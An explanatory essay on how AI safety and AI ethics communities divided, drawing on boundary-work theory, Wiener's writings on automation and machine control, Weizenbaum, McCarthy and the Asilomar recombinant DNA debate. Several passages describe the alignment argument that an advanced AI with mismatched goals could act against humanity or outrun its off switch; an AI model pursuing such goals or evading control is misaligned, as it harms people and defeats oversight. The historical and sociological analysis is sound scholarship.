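# How concern about AI risk came to be split between industry insiders and technology critics

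## What is the split over AI risk, and how do sociologists study such splits?

Two communities warn about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). One, usually called AI safety, is concerned mainly with catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including the end of humanity. The other, usually called AI ethics, is concerned mainly with fairness, accountability, labour, privacy and power in AI systems already in use. Both took shape as distinct fields from the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), though they draw on older work in the ethics and sociology of technology and in safety engineering. Both want companies to develop AI more responsibly, but many members of each treat the other as an opponent.

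The hostility often surprises newcomers. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher who took leave from the University of Texas in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in a lecture that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near synonyms. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", and he compared them to the rival Judean fronts in Monty Python. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls the quip overly pointed but truer than one might wish. Open contempt is only one form of the split. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, distinguish it from refusal to engage, polite coexistence on separate tracks, and attempts to work on shared problems without settling real disagreements. Mostly the two groups work separately.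 *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that over 80% of research collaborations stay within one field.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is broader and covers any harm on a very large scale, such as terrorism that AI makes easier. Häggström breaks the argument that AI poses an existential risk into simple steps. It is possible to build a machine far better than people at the kinds of thinking that matter for taking control of the world, and people could do so fairly soon. Unless its makers take great care, the machine's goals may differ from human ones, and it may then pursue them at humanity's expense. Getting the goals right is called the "alignment" problem.

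Present-day harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions about loans or bail, wrongful arrests, and the exploitation of the workers who label data. Someone can study these harms and still accept the argument about future machines, but many who study them doubt it. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay written to calm the quarrel, identifies how likely people think out-of-control AI is as arguably the main real difference between the camps. One side thinks such systems will eventually arrive if development continues, while the other thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Much of what else divides them, including what counts as urgent and where money should go, depends on that disagreement.

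People have also tried to distinguish the camps by calling their concerns "near-term" and "long-term", but both labels have problems. "Near-term" makes people who work on discrimination sound short-sighted, although discrimination will not end soon. "Long-term" suggests that catastrophe is far off. Häggström, who has worked mostly on the safety side, proposed dropping that label in 2024 because many experts had cut their estimates of the time until decisive AI from decades to single-digit years.

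### What "AI safety" has meant

The name "AI safety" is part of the dispute. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an essay by a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, dates the term's adoption to around 2015 and describes it as partly tactical. People who worried about extinction wanted respectability, and the term helped because it also covered stopping self-driving cars from crashing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential technical agenda from 2016, accordingly used a definition that did not mention extinction, referring instead to "unintended and harmful behavior" caused by the poor design of real-world systems.

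The broadening worked so well that researchers could now call themselves AI safety people without any interest in extinction. Those who did have that interest therefore popularised the narrower phrase "AI existential safety". Many also adopted "alignment", which by 2021 had become the more common term for technical work on existential risk. Usage then shifted again. According to the essay, one researcher recently claimed to do alignment and "not that crazy safety stuff", but might have said the reverse five years earlier.

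By March 2024 the argument over what "AI safety" means had reached a committee that advises the White House. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reports the competing positions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned of extinction for more than a decade, wanted separate names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' AI lend fairly. He suspected bias researchers of broadening the term to suppress work on preventing extinction. Alondra Nelson, who had led the drafting of the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, said that academics and technology companies' trust-and-safety teams had built the field on a broad definition, and that Britain's new institute had tried to narrow it.

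There is some evidence for each history. The 2016 definition is broad, which fits Nelson's account. But Albergotti reports that until recently people who worked on algorithmic bias or surveillance saw themselves as part of a separate field, which fits Yudkowsky's version better. Some in the industry worried, more practically, that a word covering both bioweapons and the ethnic mix of AI-generated pictures would come to mean "woke AI" to conservatives. The essay on the term's history reports that this happened, that the Trump administration and technology interests used the association to dismiss concerns about both extinction and unemployment, and that some organisations adopted the label "AI security" instead.

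Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, distinguish three meanings of "AI safety". The broadest covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from any AI system. A narrower one limits the field entirely or mainly to catastrophic risks. For example, the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical researchers, cites the danger that misaligned AI may pose to civilisation as its reason for existing. The third defines the field by its methods, as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude philosophical arguments about why a machine might seek power. People switch between these meanings without noticing. The Wikipedia entry that Harding and Kirk-Giannini examined opened with the broad meaning and then stressed existential risk.

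Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the broad conception, partly because the boundaries of a field affect who gets money and whom governments consult. If work on bias would reduce harm, a definition that excludes the people who do it could hold that work back. Their proposal would still leave out the parts of AI ethics that are not about reducing harm, such as who may legitimately hold power over others, or what justice requires for a person whom a system has already injured.

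The term "AI ethics" is no more settled. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, describes a dispute over whether it refers to a broad movement against technological harm or to a narrower set of principles and toolkits that companies promote to fend off regulation, a practice critics call ethics-washing. Several scholars whom outsiders would consider central to AI ethics reject the name. Ruha Benjamin said that many of them "do not frame our work as 'ethical AI'". The label also implies that the other camp has no ethicists, although some of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI are longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

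### Whom people fear for, and whom they work for

Which harms a person fears most is a separate question from where that person stands towards the AI companies. The usual picture merges the two, with people inside the industry warning of doom and people outside it studying bias. An insider works for, funds or regularly advises the companies that build advanced AI. A critic studies the industry's conduct or campaigns against it from outside, whatever job the critic held before. Insiders and critics can each worry most about doom or about bias, and there are real people in all four groups.

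| | Insider | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| **Mainly concerned with catastrophe** | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Eliezer Yudkowsky, researcher and campaigner |
| **Mainly concerned with present-day harms** | Timnit Gebru, while co-leading Google's Ethical AI team | Alondra Nelson, Institute for Advanced Study |

Amodei heads Anthropic, a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models). Häggström observes that the heads of the three leading labs all signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk while continuing to race ahead. Yudkowsky fears much the same outcome, but he has written that governments might need to order airstrikes on data centres. Häggström, a mathematician at a Swedish university who thinks it may be necessary to slow AI development, belongs near Yudkowsky in the table.

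Gebru's case is the most instructive because she changed columns but stayed in the same row. As Green recounts, Google employed her to study the ethics of AI, then objected to a paper she had written with colleagues on the limitations and harms of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The company pressed them to retract it and fired both leaders of the team. Gebru's relation to the industry changed, and with it the way most people now classify her, but she still worked on the same subject. Nelson has criticised the industry from government and from academia, arguing that digital technologies left unchecked serve power and profit at the expense of rights. AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation, belongs in the same cell, although it also takes long-term risks seriously. It rejects artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks)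 as the sole focus.

Arguments about the rows need to be judged separately from arguments about the columns. The charge that talk of extinction helps companies recruit staff or shape regulation is about the columns, while the question of whether a machine could escape human control is about the rows. Companies could gain from the fear whether or not the danger is real, so answering one question does not settle the other.

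The table's four cells do not fit everyone. Kasirzadeh, for example, works across the two fields and holds posts at both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind. The table also has no row for accelerationists, who want AI developed faster and think excessive caution is the greater danger. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for American public radio, describes a range of competing voices rather than two sides. Its lead image shows Gebru and Amodei alongside Steve Bannon and the White House adviser David Sacks.

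### Boundary-work

Sociologists of science can study quarrels of this kind as boundary-work, a concept from Gieryn's (1983) *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. Scientists do boundary-work when they publicly attribute selected qualities to science so that it compares well with some rival activity, and so win or defend authority, money and independence. Philosophers had long looked for the property that separates science from everything else; Karl Popper, for example, proposed that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. Gieryn instead asked how scientists draw the line in practice, and what they gain by drawing it where they do.

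His main case is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London in the second half of the nineteenth century, when British scientists had few posts and little public money. The churches stood in their way because they had authority over explanations of nature and over much of education. Engineers and craftsmen were also an obstacle, because they had built the steam engine and the telegraph, and many Britons believed they had done so without help from science.

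To distinguish science from religion, Tyndall described it as useful, empirical, sceptical and free of emotion. He encouraged a proposal to test the power of prayer by making one hospital the object of national prayer and comparing its death rates before and after. Nobody ran the experiment, but the proposal illustrated his claim that scientists test their theories against facts and clergymen do not. To distinguish science from engineering, he instead described it as theoretical, because it sought the hidden causes that a brewer or mechanic working by trial and error never learned. He also called it pure, a discipline of the mind that needed no more practical use than Homer's *Iliad*.

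Gieryn explains why the second description made sense for a man seeking funds. If science were merely useful, the government could leave industrialists to pay for it out of their profits, as the prime minister William Gladstone often argued. Oxford and Cambridge were also unlikely to expand their science teaching for the sake of industry.

In the phrenology dispute, both sides claimed to be scientists. Phrenologists held that the brain has a separate organ for each mental faculty, and that bumps on the skull reveal the size of these organs. George Combe was their champion in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Anatomists and their allies argued that his theories were too vague to test, that he had religious and political ambitions, and that he appealed to popular opinion instead of to experts. When the philosopher William Hamilton produced measurements that contradicted phrenology, Combe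 replied that it was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. He told his audiences to observe nature for themselves, and compared himself to Galileo, whom the experts of his day had also rejected. Combe lost the dispute and was denied the university's chair of logic. The British Association for the Advancement of Science refused him a phrenological section, although physiologists absorbed some phrenological ideas.

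Gieryn's last case was then only a year old. Officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was using published American research to build weapons, and in August 1982 the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due to be presented at an engineering conference. The following month, a National Academy of Sciences panel published a report that distinguished basic research at universities from the applications others make of it. The panel concluded that the leaks came from espionage, trade and equipment sales, and that university science should therefore stay free of controls. Elsewhere in the report, where the panel hinted that basic research needed more money, it blurred this distinction by presenting such research as the foundation of American technological leadership.

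Gieryn concludes from these cases that experts are likely to use boundary-work on three occasions. The first is expansion, when a group wants authority over an area that another profession holds, as Tyndall did. The second is monopoly, when it wants to expel competitors by calling them amateurs or pseudo-scientists, as happened to Combe. The third is protection of autonomy, when it wants to avoid outside control by placing the blame for bad consequences elsewhere, as the Academy's panel did.

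Green applied the idea to technology ethics, where he finds companies and engineers claiming the authority to define "ethical." One of his examples fits the motive of autonomy. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on a European Commission expert group of 52 members, including four ethicists, and his job was to draft "red lines" that AI should not cross. Metzinger says the industry's representatives had the red lines removed. This is one aggrieved participant's account, though the group's make-up makes it easier to believe.

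Sociologists had explained professional ideologies in two ways, which Gieryn combines. "Interest" theories, which go back to Marx, treat ideologies as weapons in a struggle for advantage. "Strain" theories, associated with Talcott Parsons, treat them as responses to the contradictory demands of a social role. Science contains real contradictions, so scientists can honestly describe their work in more than one way, and their interests guide which description they choose for a given audience. Gieryn takes care not to accuse Tyndall or the panel of bad faith because, as he writes, "science is both pure and applied, theoretical and empirical".

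Boundary-work also doesn't count as evidence against the claims people make while doing it. Edinburgh's anatomists had posts and reputations to protect, but they were right to reject phrenology. Likewise, a researcher who gains funding by warning of extinction from AI, or standing by mocking that warning, may still be right.

### Shared habits and shared words

Boundary-work explains why people draw lines, but not why sincere people on either side find different things convincing. Sociologists explain that with the idea of an epistemic culture, the shared practices by which a community produces claims and decides which to believe. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, locate the AI safety community's culture in web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. AI ethics has its own practices, rooted in critical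 theory and the social study of technology. When the two communities meet, a difference in manners can be enough to cause offense. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* relays anecdotes of safety researchers who attended ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the risk of rogue AI. Such questions were normal in the researchers' own community, but their hosts felt interrogated.

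A boundary object is a thing or term that helps several communities cooperate because each can use it in its own way, without agreeing on exactly what it means. Wang (2024) applies the idea to "AI safety" in *Contesting AI Safety*. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* treats discrimination as a matter of safety, while California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either standard and fail the other. Yet the looseness that Yudkowsky objected to allowed a coalition to form, and President Biden's executive order on AI could bring civil rights, disruption to jobs and biosecurity together under the word "safety".

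### An example: "speculative" and "not technical"

In a public debate in June 2023, Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts among the AI ethicists, dismissed existential risk from AI as "just science fiction". A milder charge is that the risk is "speculative". People who make either charge are making a claim about probability, which evidence could bear on. They are also dividing people into those who deal in observed facts and those who deal in imagined ones, much as Tyndall separated scientists from clergymen. Tyndall was himself dismissed in this way when he advised the British government on lighting its lighthouses. He lost the argument to engineers who had an emotional case against "speculative men of ideas", in the words of a historian quoted by Gieryn.

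People use the label "not technical" to exclude in the other direction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list it among the ways people dismiss AI ethics, on the grounds that its problems are "non-technical" and so irrelevant to humanity's long-term future. If expertise means mathematics and engineering, a sociologist who knows how judges actually use a risk score has little standing to speak about it.

The labels "technical" and "science fiction" do not divide AI safety from AI ethics where the people who use them suppose. Much of AI safety is not technical, including the philosophical arguments about power-seeking machines and the proposals to license large models, while much of AI ethics is technical, including the mathematical work on measuring fairness. People seldom apply either label to their own side as a test, and that selectiveness is characteristic of boundary-work. Häggström answers the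 charge of science fiction by pointing out that someone in 1920 would have said the same of a moon landing in 1969. His reply addresses the label but not the probability of a catastrophe, which depends on what AI systems become able to do and what goals they pursue.

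## Did early critics of computing hold the two worries together?

At least one early critic, Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), held both worries. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He warned that automatic factories would put people out of work and that machines might pursue the wrong goals too fast for anyone to stop them.

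### Wiener on jobs

In August 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union. A leading industrial corporation had asked him whether it should go into automatic control devices. In the letter, now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he set out the technical advice he could have given. A small, cheap, fast computer would turn readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers into the movement of shafts. Sensors would report the shafts' position back to the computer, which would correct itself. Manufacturers could mass-produce the device and program it for one industry after another, until they reached "the factory without employees". Wiener thought that, with industry organised as it was, the unemployment "can only be disastrous". He guessed that the crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or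 within two if a war forced employers to replace mobilised workers.

Wiener had turned the corporation down, but he did not think refusal was enough, because the ideas were "very much in the air" and someone else would soon sell them. He promised to support Reuther's union without payment, whether it chose to help produce the machines itself and secure the profits for an organisation dedicated to labour, or to try to suppress the ideas completely. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would have to look for a company with a liberal labour policy, but he knew of none that was both honest and strong enough to keep the invention in its own hands.

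In an open letter, Wiener (1947) refused a request for his work bearing on guided missiles. In his autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he describes deciding to move from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity" about the dangers of the new machines. In a 1949 newspaper essay, which remained unpublished until the journalist John Markoff reported on it in the *New York Times*, he predicted "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factory owners adopted the new machines and kept valuing human beings as they already did. He blamed the way owners valued people at least as much as the machines, and in that respect he sounds like a present-day scholar of AI ethics.

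In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), written for the general public, Wiener was more specific about whose jobs were at risk. He expected machines that replaced judgment as well as muscle to reach car makers and wholesale grocers, but not corner groceries and garages, which were too small or did work that was too varied. He thought farm labourers had some protection because crops and weather vary so much.

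Reuther did respond to automation, but not with the plan Wiener had proposed. According to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020), he bargained for a guaranteed annual wage, which would weaken employers' incentive to replace workers with machines, and later pressed for federal job training and aid to distressed communities. The essay *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* reports that more than a million American factory workers, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, lost their jobs in the first wave of automation, but that over the long run automation seems to have raised overall unemployment far less than Wiener feared.

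### Wiener on control

In December 1959 Wiener gave a lecture on the other danger, which *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He began by attacking the popular reassurance that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it. His counterexample was an IBM program for playing checkers. A simple game-playing program gives fixed weights to such things as captured pieces and mobility, adds them up for each possible move, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also periodically reviews past games to work out which weights would have gone best with winning. After ten to twenty hours of this, the checkers program could beat its programmer.

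Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand anything a machine does, but the machine may finish doing it before they understand it. He compared its operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they can no longer sense the position of their limbs. An operator may likewise have a working off switch but not realize until too late that it needs to be used.

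Speed is dangerous because the instructions may be wrong. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum output, the owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener's other example was nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so the military would have to use war games. If the scoring differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt should first make certain that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire". Researchers now call this the alignment problem.

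Wiener held both worries and used the image of the slave for each, but he did not work them into a single theory. In a 1949 letter, he told Reuther that workers who compete with slaves, human or mechanical, must accept the conditions of slaves. In a 1960 article, he pointed out that a master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but cannot have both completely. Workers have to fear the owners of industry in the letter, whereas in the article the factory owner is himself a victim, and the others at risk are the nation and "we". The article doesn't discuss unemployment, although Wiener returned to the subject in the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a book about cybernetics and religion.

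### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who wrote the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and, except when it malfunctions, puts out only what has been put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. He thought anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

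Wiener had set out to refute this reassurance, and it does not deal with his best examples. The bottle factory has no will either, but it ruins its owner by doing what the program specifies, and the danger in the war game comes from steps a machine derives from a badly chosen goal. Samuel's objection is stronger against the passage about slaves, which does suggest a machine with ambitions of its own. There Wiener recalled clever Greeks who dominated their Roman masters and said that the dominance of machines was coming "nearer and nearer".

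Samuel's denial carried weight because he knew the program better than anyone, but he also had a reason to make it, since he worked for a company that sold computers. He also contrasted engineering with magic, which placed the worry itself outside technical discussion, a move Gieryn calls boundary-work. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel told social scientists that the subject was "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

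He had not softened two decades later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commenting on an early paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears largely unjustified and an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. The same comments show that the two men had once been close on the question of will. In 1952 Wiener had thought the dangers of the machine were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel also noted, fairly, that the automatic factory had still not been fully realised in 1981.

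### Good and Weizenbaum

Two later writers each developed one side of Wiener's concerns. I. J. Good was a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

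That proviso contains much of the later case for AI safety, but Good was mainly interested in how to build the machine. He thought its designers would need to know more about the brain, and his summary of the paper is largely about how groups of brain cells might store memory and meaning, with no mention of owners or workers.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had a similar view of what machines might do but a quite different worry. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should not give some tasks to computers, however capable computers become. His argument did not rest on machines never becoming very intelligent, though the book is easy to misread that way. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he corrected that reading by quoting his own statement that he saw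 "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. But he thought its intelligence would always be alien to ours in some human affairs, because a computer cannot grow up among people as a person does.

Weizenbaum's main example was psychotherapy. A surgeon has to treat a patient as an object during an operation, but should remember that the patient is a whole person. Weizenbaum feared that therapy by computer would teach patients to see *themselves* as objects, which he did not think anyone could call a cure. He was also concerned about who would use the technology. The Defense Department was funding research on speech recognition, which he said it saw as a long step towards a "fully automated battlefield", and he expected governments to use the results for eavesdropping. These are arguments about dignity, surveillance and military power. He granted that a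 computer might become extremely intelligent, but did not argue that it might take over.

### Who may judge AI?

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and founded Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote the fiercest response. According to Weizenbaum, who was angry about the review but quoted McCarthy's words in several places, McCarthy repeatedly traced the book's positions to "new left" ideology and warned outsiders that a struggle over appointments and tenure at MIT lay behind the book. McCarthy also raised a substantive objection, asking what could be wrong with using a computer program if it cured patients. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that one has to ask what harm the cure does.

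The question about cures is an argument that readers can judge on its merits. The remarks about politics and tenure are boundary-work of the kind that expels a rival, because they give readers a reason to discount Weizenbaum without considering his arguments. Both reflected a deeper dispute about authority. McCarthy challenged Weizenbaum to show him "a way to knowledge besides science". If there is none, philosophers and moralists have little to contribute to decisions about AI. Weizenbaum answered that any authentic model of man must rest on philosophical and moral thinking, and that people do not need experts to tell them what is right.

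Other scientists at Stanford were milder. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, found the book a mixture of "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading". Buchanan (1976), in a review of the same title, thought that even readers who were not alarmed by the book could use it to sharpen their moral criteria. In an email that September, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that Lederberg had revised his review, partly in response to Weizenbaum's comments, while McCarthy did not seem inclined to change his. Some of the book's faults were real, and the historian Sarasin (2022), who reread it decades later, found it backward-looking, sweeping and contradictory.

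McCarthy applied similar standards to other outsiders. In 1988 he drafted a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection by philosophers and sociologists. He complained that one contributor's 124 notes cited none of the past thirty years' technical literature, and that another's knowledge of AI's culture was third-hand. Those complaints are fair if accurate, and he praised a sociologist in the same volume for a useful classification of expert systems. But he also held that anyone who wanted to show that a machine could not do something had to prove a theorem, and that critics could be most useful by reading current papers and devising the easiest problem that existing methods could not solve. These standards left no room for Weizenbaum's question of whether a machine *should* do something.

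According to the same review, McCarthy invented the name "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics, so that he would not have to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. His stated objection to cybernetics was the technical one that its focus on analog feedback was misguided. This is not evidence that he wanted to get away from Wiener's moral concerns, although the new field did develop at some distance from Wiener.

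### Practitioners who organised

Weizenbaum was not the only critic inside computing. The Outline describes Computer People for Peace, a network of anti-war activists in the industry that began in 1968 or 1969. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility lasted longer, until 2013. It grew out of an online discussion in October 1981 among computer scientists at Stanford and at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007*.

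The group first focused on the computerisation of war, questioning the American military's plans to use AI in combat and then the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. Its dissolution notice, in Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, describes how it became a "big tent" for many other issues, including privacy and the design of computer systems. Its agenda therefore included both a possible catastrophe and everyday harms, though the catastrophe was a war that people would start or mismanage, not a machine beyond anyone's control.

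McCarthy also disputed the group's idea of responsibility. In *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (1984), he wrote that part of a computer professional's duty is to recognise the opportunities computers offer and help to realise them. Yet he complained that many organisations used computers mainly to do their old work more cheaply and with less skilled staff, a criticism Wiener might have shared.

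### Two claims on one ancestor

Both of today's communities can claim Wiener. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* notes a "strong overlap" between the 1960 article and discussions of AI risk on that forum, where much of the AI safety community took shape. Wang likewise traces existential risk to that article and treats its intellectual history as separate from that of work on discrimination. Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, instead presents him as someone who foresaw the social and ethical effects of computing as a whole. Which community Wiener seems to belong to depends largely on which of his texts one reads, since someone who had only his letter to Reuther would be unlikely to connect him with existential risk.

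Wiener could consistently fear both that owners would use machines against workers and that a machine might not do what its owner wanted. A united movement that later broke apart is harder to find. Wiener's appeal to the unions produced no lasting alliance, Good and Weizenbaum pursued different problems, and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which named an award after Wiener, began 17 years after his death. That history fits the view of the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to calling the present split a "schism" because the word implies an earlier unity.

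## How did earlier technologies divide insiders from critics?

Long before the quarrel over AI, scientists argued about which of a technology's dangers deserved attention and who was fit to judge them. Insiders raised alarms about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and nuclear weapons, and in each case other people thought the alarm too narrow or exaggerated. Molecular biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering and put off the political questions. Nanotechnology researchers drove out the futurists who had made their field famous, whereas opponents of nuclear weapons campaigned at the same time against harm that was already happening and a catastrophe they feared.

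### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a course at Cold Spring Harbor in New York about one of the laboratory's planned experiments. It would put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her teacher Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and Berg eventually postponed the experiment. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during the controversy that followed.

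Pollack feared that the bacterium might spread cancer. Mertz had other worries as well. As an undergraduate she had taken a class with Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted society to discuss who would decide how doctors used genetic manipulation, and on whom. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), she gave up recombinant DNA work altogether because she believed that society, not scientists, should judge whether a discovery was for society's benefit. Students at a summer school in Sicily that year also wanted to talk about ethics, and argued until midnight over Berg's plans. Berg wanted to discuss health hazards instead but "couldn't get a word in edgewise", according to a 1978 history quoted in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025).

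Official discussion soon focused on health hazards. In 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen had found a simple way to splice genes. Alarmed colleagues asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the Academy put Berg in charge. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. Professional interests affected even who signed. Cohen worked on plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria exchange, and he threatened to write his own letter when he heard that no plasmid expert had helped to draft this one. Berg then asked him to sign.

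Researchers observed the moratorium until about 150 of them met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Berg made the final decision on whom to invite. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until it ended. Four lawyers also attended. One of them recalls in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that their job was to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped.

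Most of the discussion was about containment. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory with equipment and careful procedure. Biological containment, which the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner championed, uses bacteria and viruses too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. The organisers spent the last night writing a statement that graded experiments by risk and matched each grade to a level of containment. After a disorderly final morning, only four or five people voted against it. An NIH committee adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

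One attendee, Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, doubted that the participants were competent even on this subject. He asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little. He later described the meeting as "a bunch of innocents abroad". Molecular biologists knew how to make the new organisms, but people with Anderson's experience were at least as qualified to judge what an escaped one would do.

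### What Asilomar left out

The organisers deliberately excluded weapons from the meeting. In his opening remarks, David Baltimore called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", but said the meeting was not designed to deal with that. One working group had asked for an international treaty against building engineered organisms for military purposes. The organisers dropped the request, and Baltimore explained that participants disagreed over whether banning experiments was a practical question or a philosophical one about freedom of inquiry. Berg substituted a vaguer sentence saying that some experiments should not go ahead with the containment then available. Cobb points out that the Soviet Union had already started a secret programme to develop recombinant DNA weapons. A declaration by biologists would hardly have stopped that programme, since the Biological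 Weapons Convention did not. Still, the hazard the organisers set aside was more real than most of those the meeting debated.

The conference agenda also left out altering human beings. When the head of another working group asked Signer about the risks of hybrid organisms, Signer proposed discussing eugenics and who controls the direction of research. He did not take part in the conference. The wider American debate then shifted in the same direction. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* traces how, between 1975 and 1977, public attention turned from the genetic engineering of people, which had been central at the start of the decade, to accidental releases and who should regulate laboratories.

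The third omission was ownership, in which some of the participants had a direct interest. Cohen disclosed his and Boyer's technique to Stanford's licensing office on 24 June 1974, a month before the letter with both their names on it appeared. Stanford applied for a patent that November. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work, but he knew of the application. Boyer's company, Genentech, was founded in 1976. Stanford's licensing manager assured the NIH that the university would use the patent to prevent misuse, but conceded that the main safeguard was scientists' own restraint. Yi doubts that patents regulated much, because researchers at the University of California broke the new safety rules in the race to clone the gene for insulin.

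### Science for the People and the Cambridge hearings

Science for the People was an organisation of left-wing scientists who had supported the civil rights movement and opposed the Vietnam War. Its genetic engineering group sent the conference an open letter saying that molecular biologists were not "capable of wisely regulating this development alone" and asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The letter's writers knew the science well: they worked at Harvard, MIT and Boston University, and one of them, Jonathan Beckwith, had led the first team to isolate a gene. They were critics because they thought the public should help decide how the research was regulated.

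The organisers handed out copies of the letter, but the conference never formally discussed it, and Brenner said most people "just read and threw away" the document. But the group was absent partly by choice. Berg had invited Beckwith, who did not come. Another member, Jonathan King, thought attending would have been "a set-up", with one left-winger among 150 people.

Recombinant DNA research became a public controversy anyway. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes how Harvard's plan for a containment laboratory reached the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1976, on the day the NIH issued its first official guidelines. The mayor, Al Vellucci, who enjoyed annoying Harvard, asked whether this was "the answer to Dr. Frankenstein's dream". Science for the People distributed a flyer that helped fill the hall. Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month moratorium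 and a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer, a community activist and an ethicist. The board visited laboratories, staged a debate between Nobel laureates and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. Cambridge followed its advice and passed the country's first city law on recombinant DNA, which in effect made the NIH guidelines local law. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills on the subject, and Berg complained that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous".

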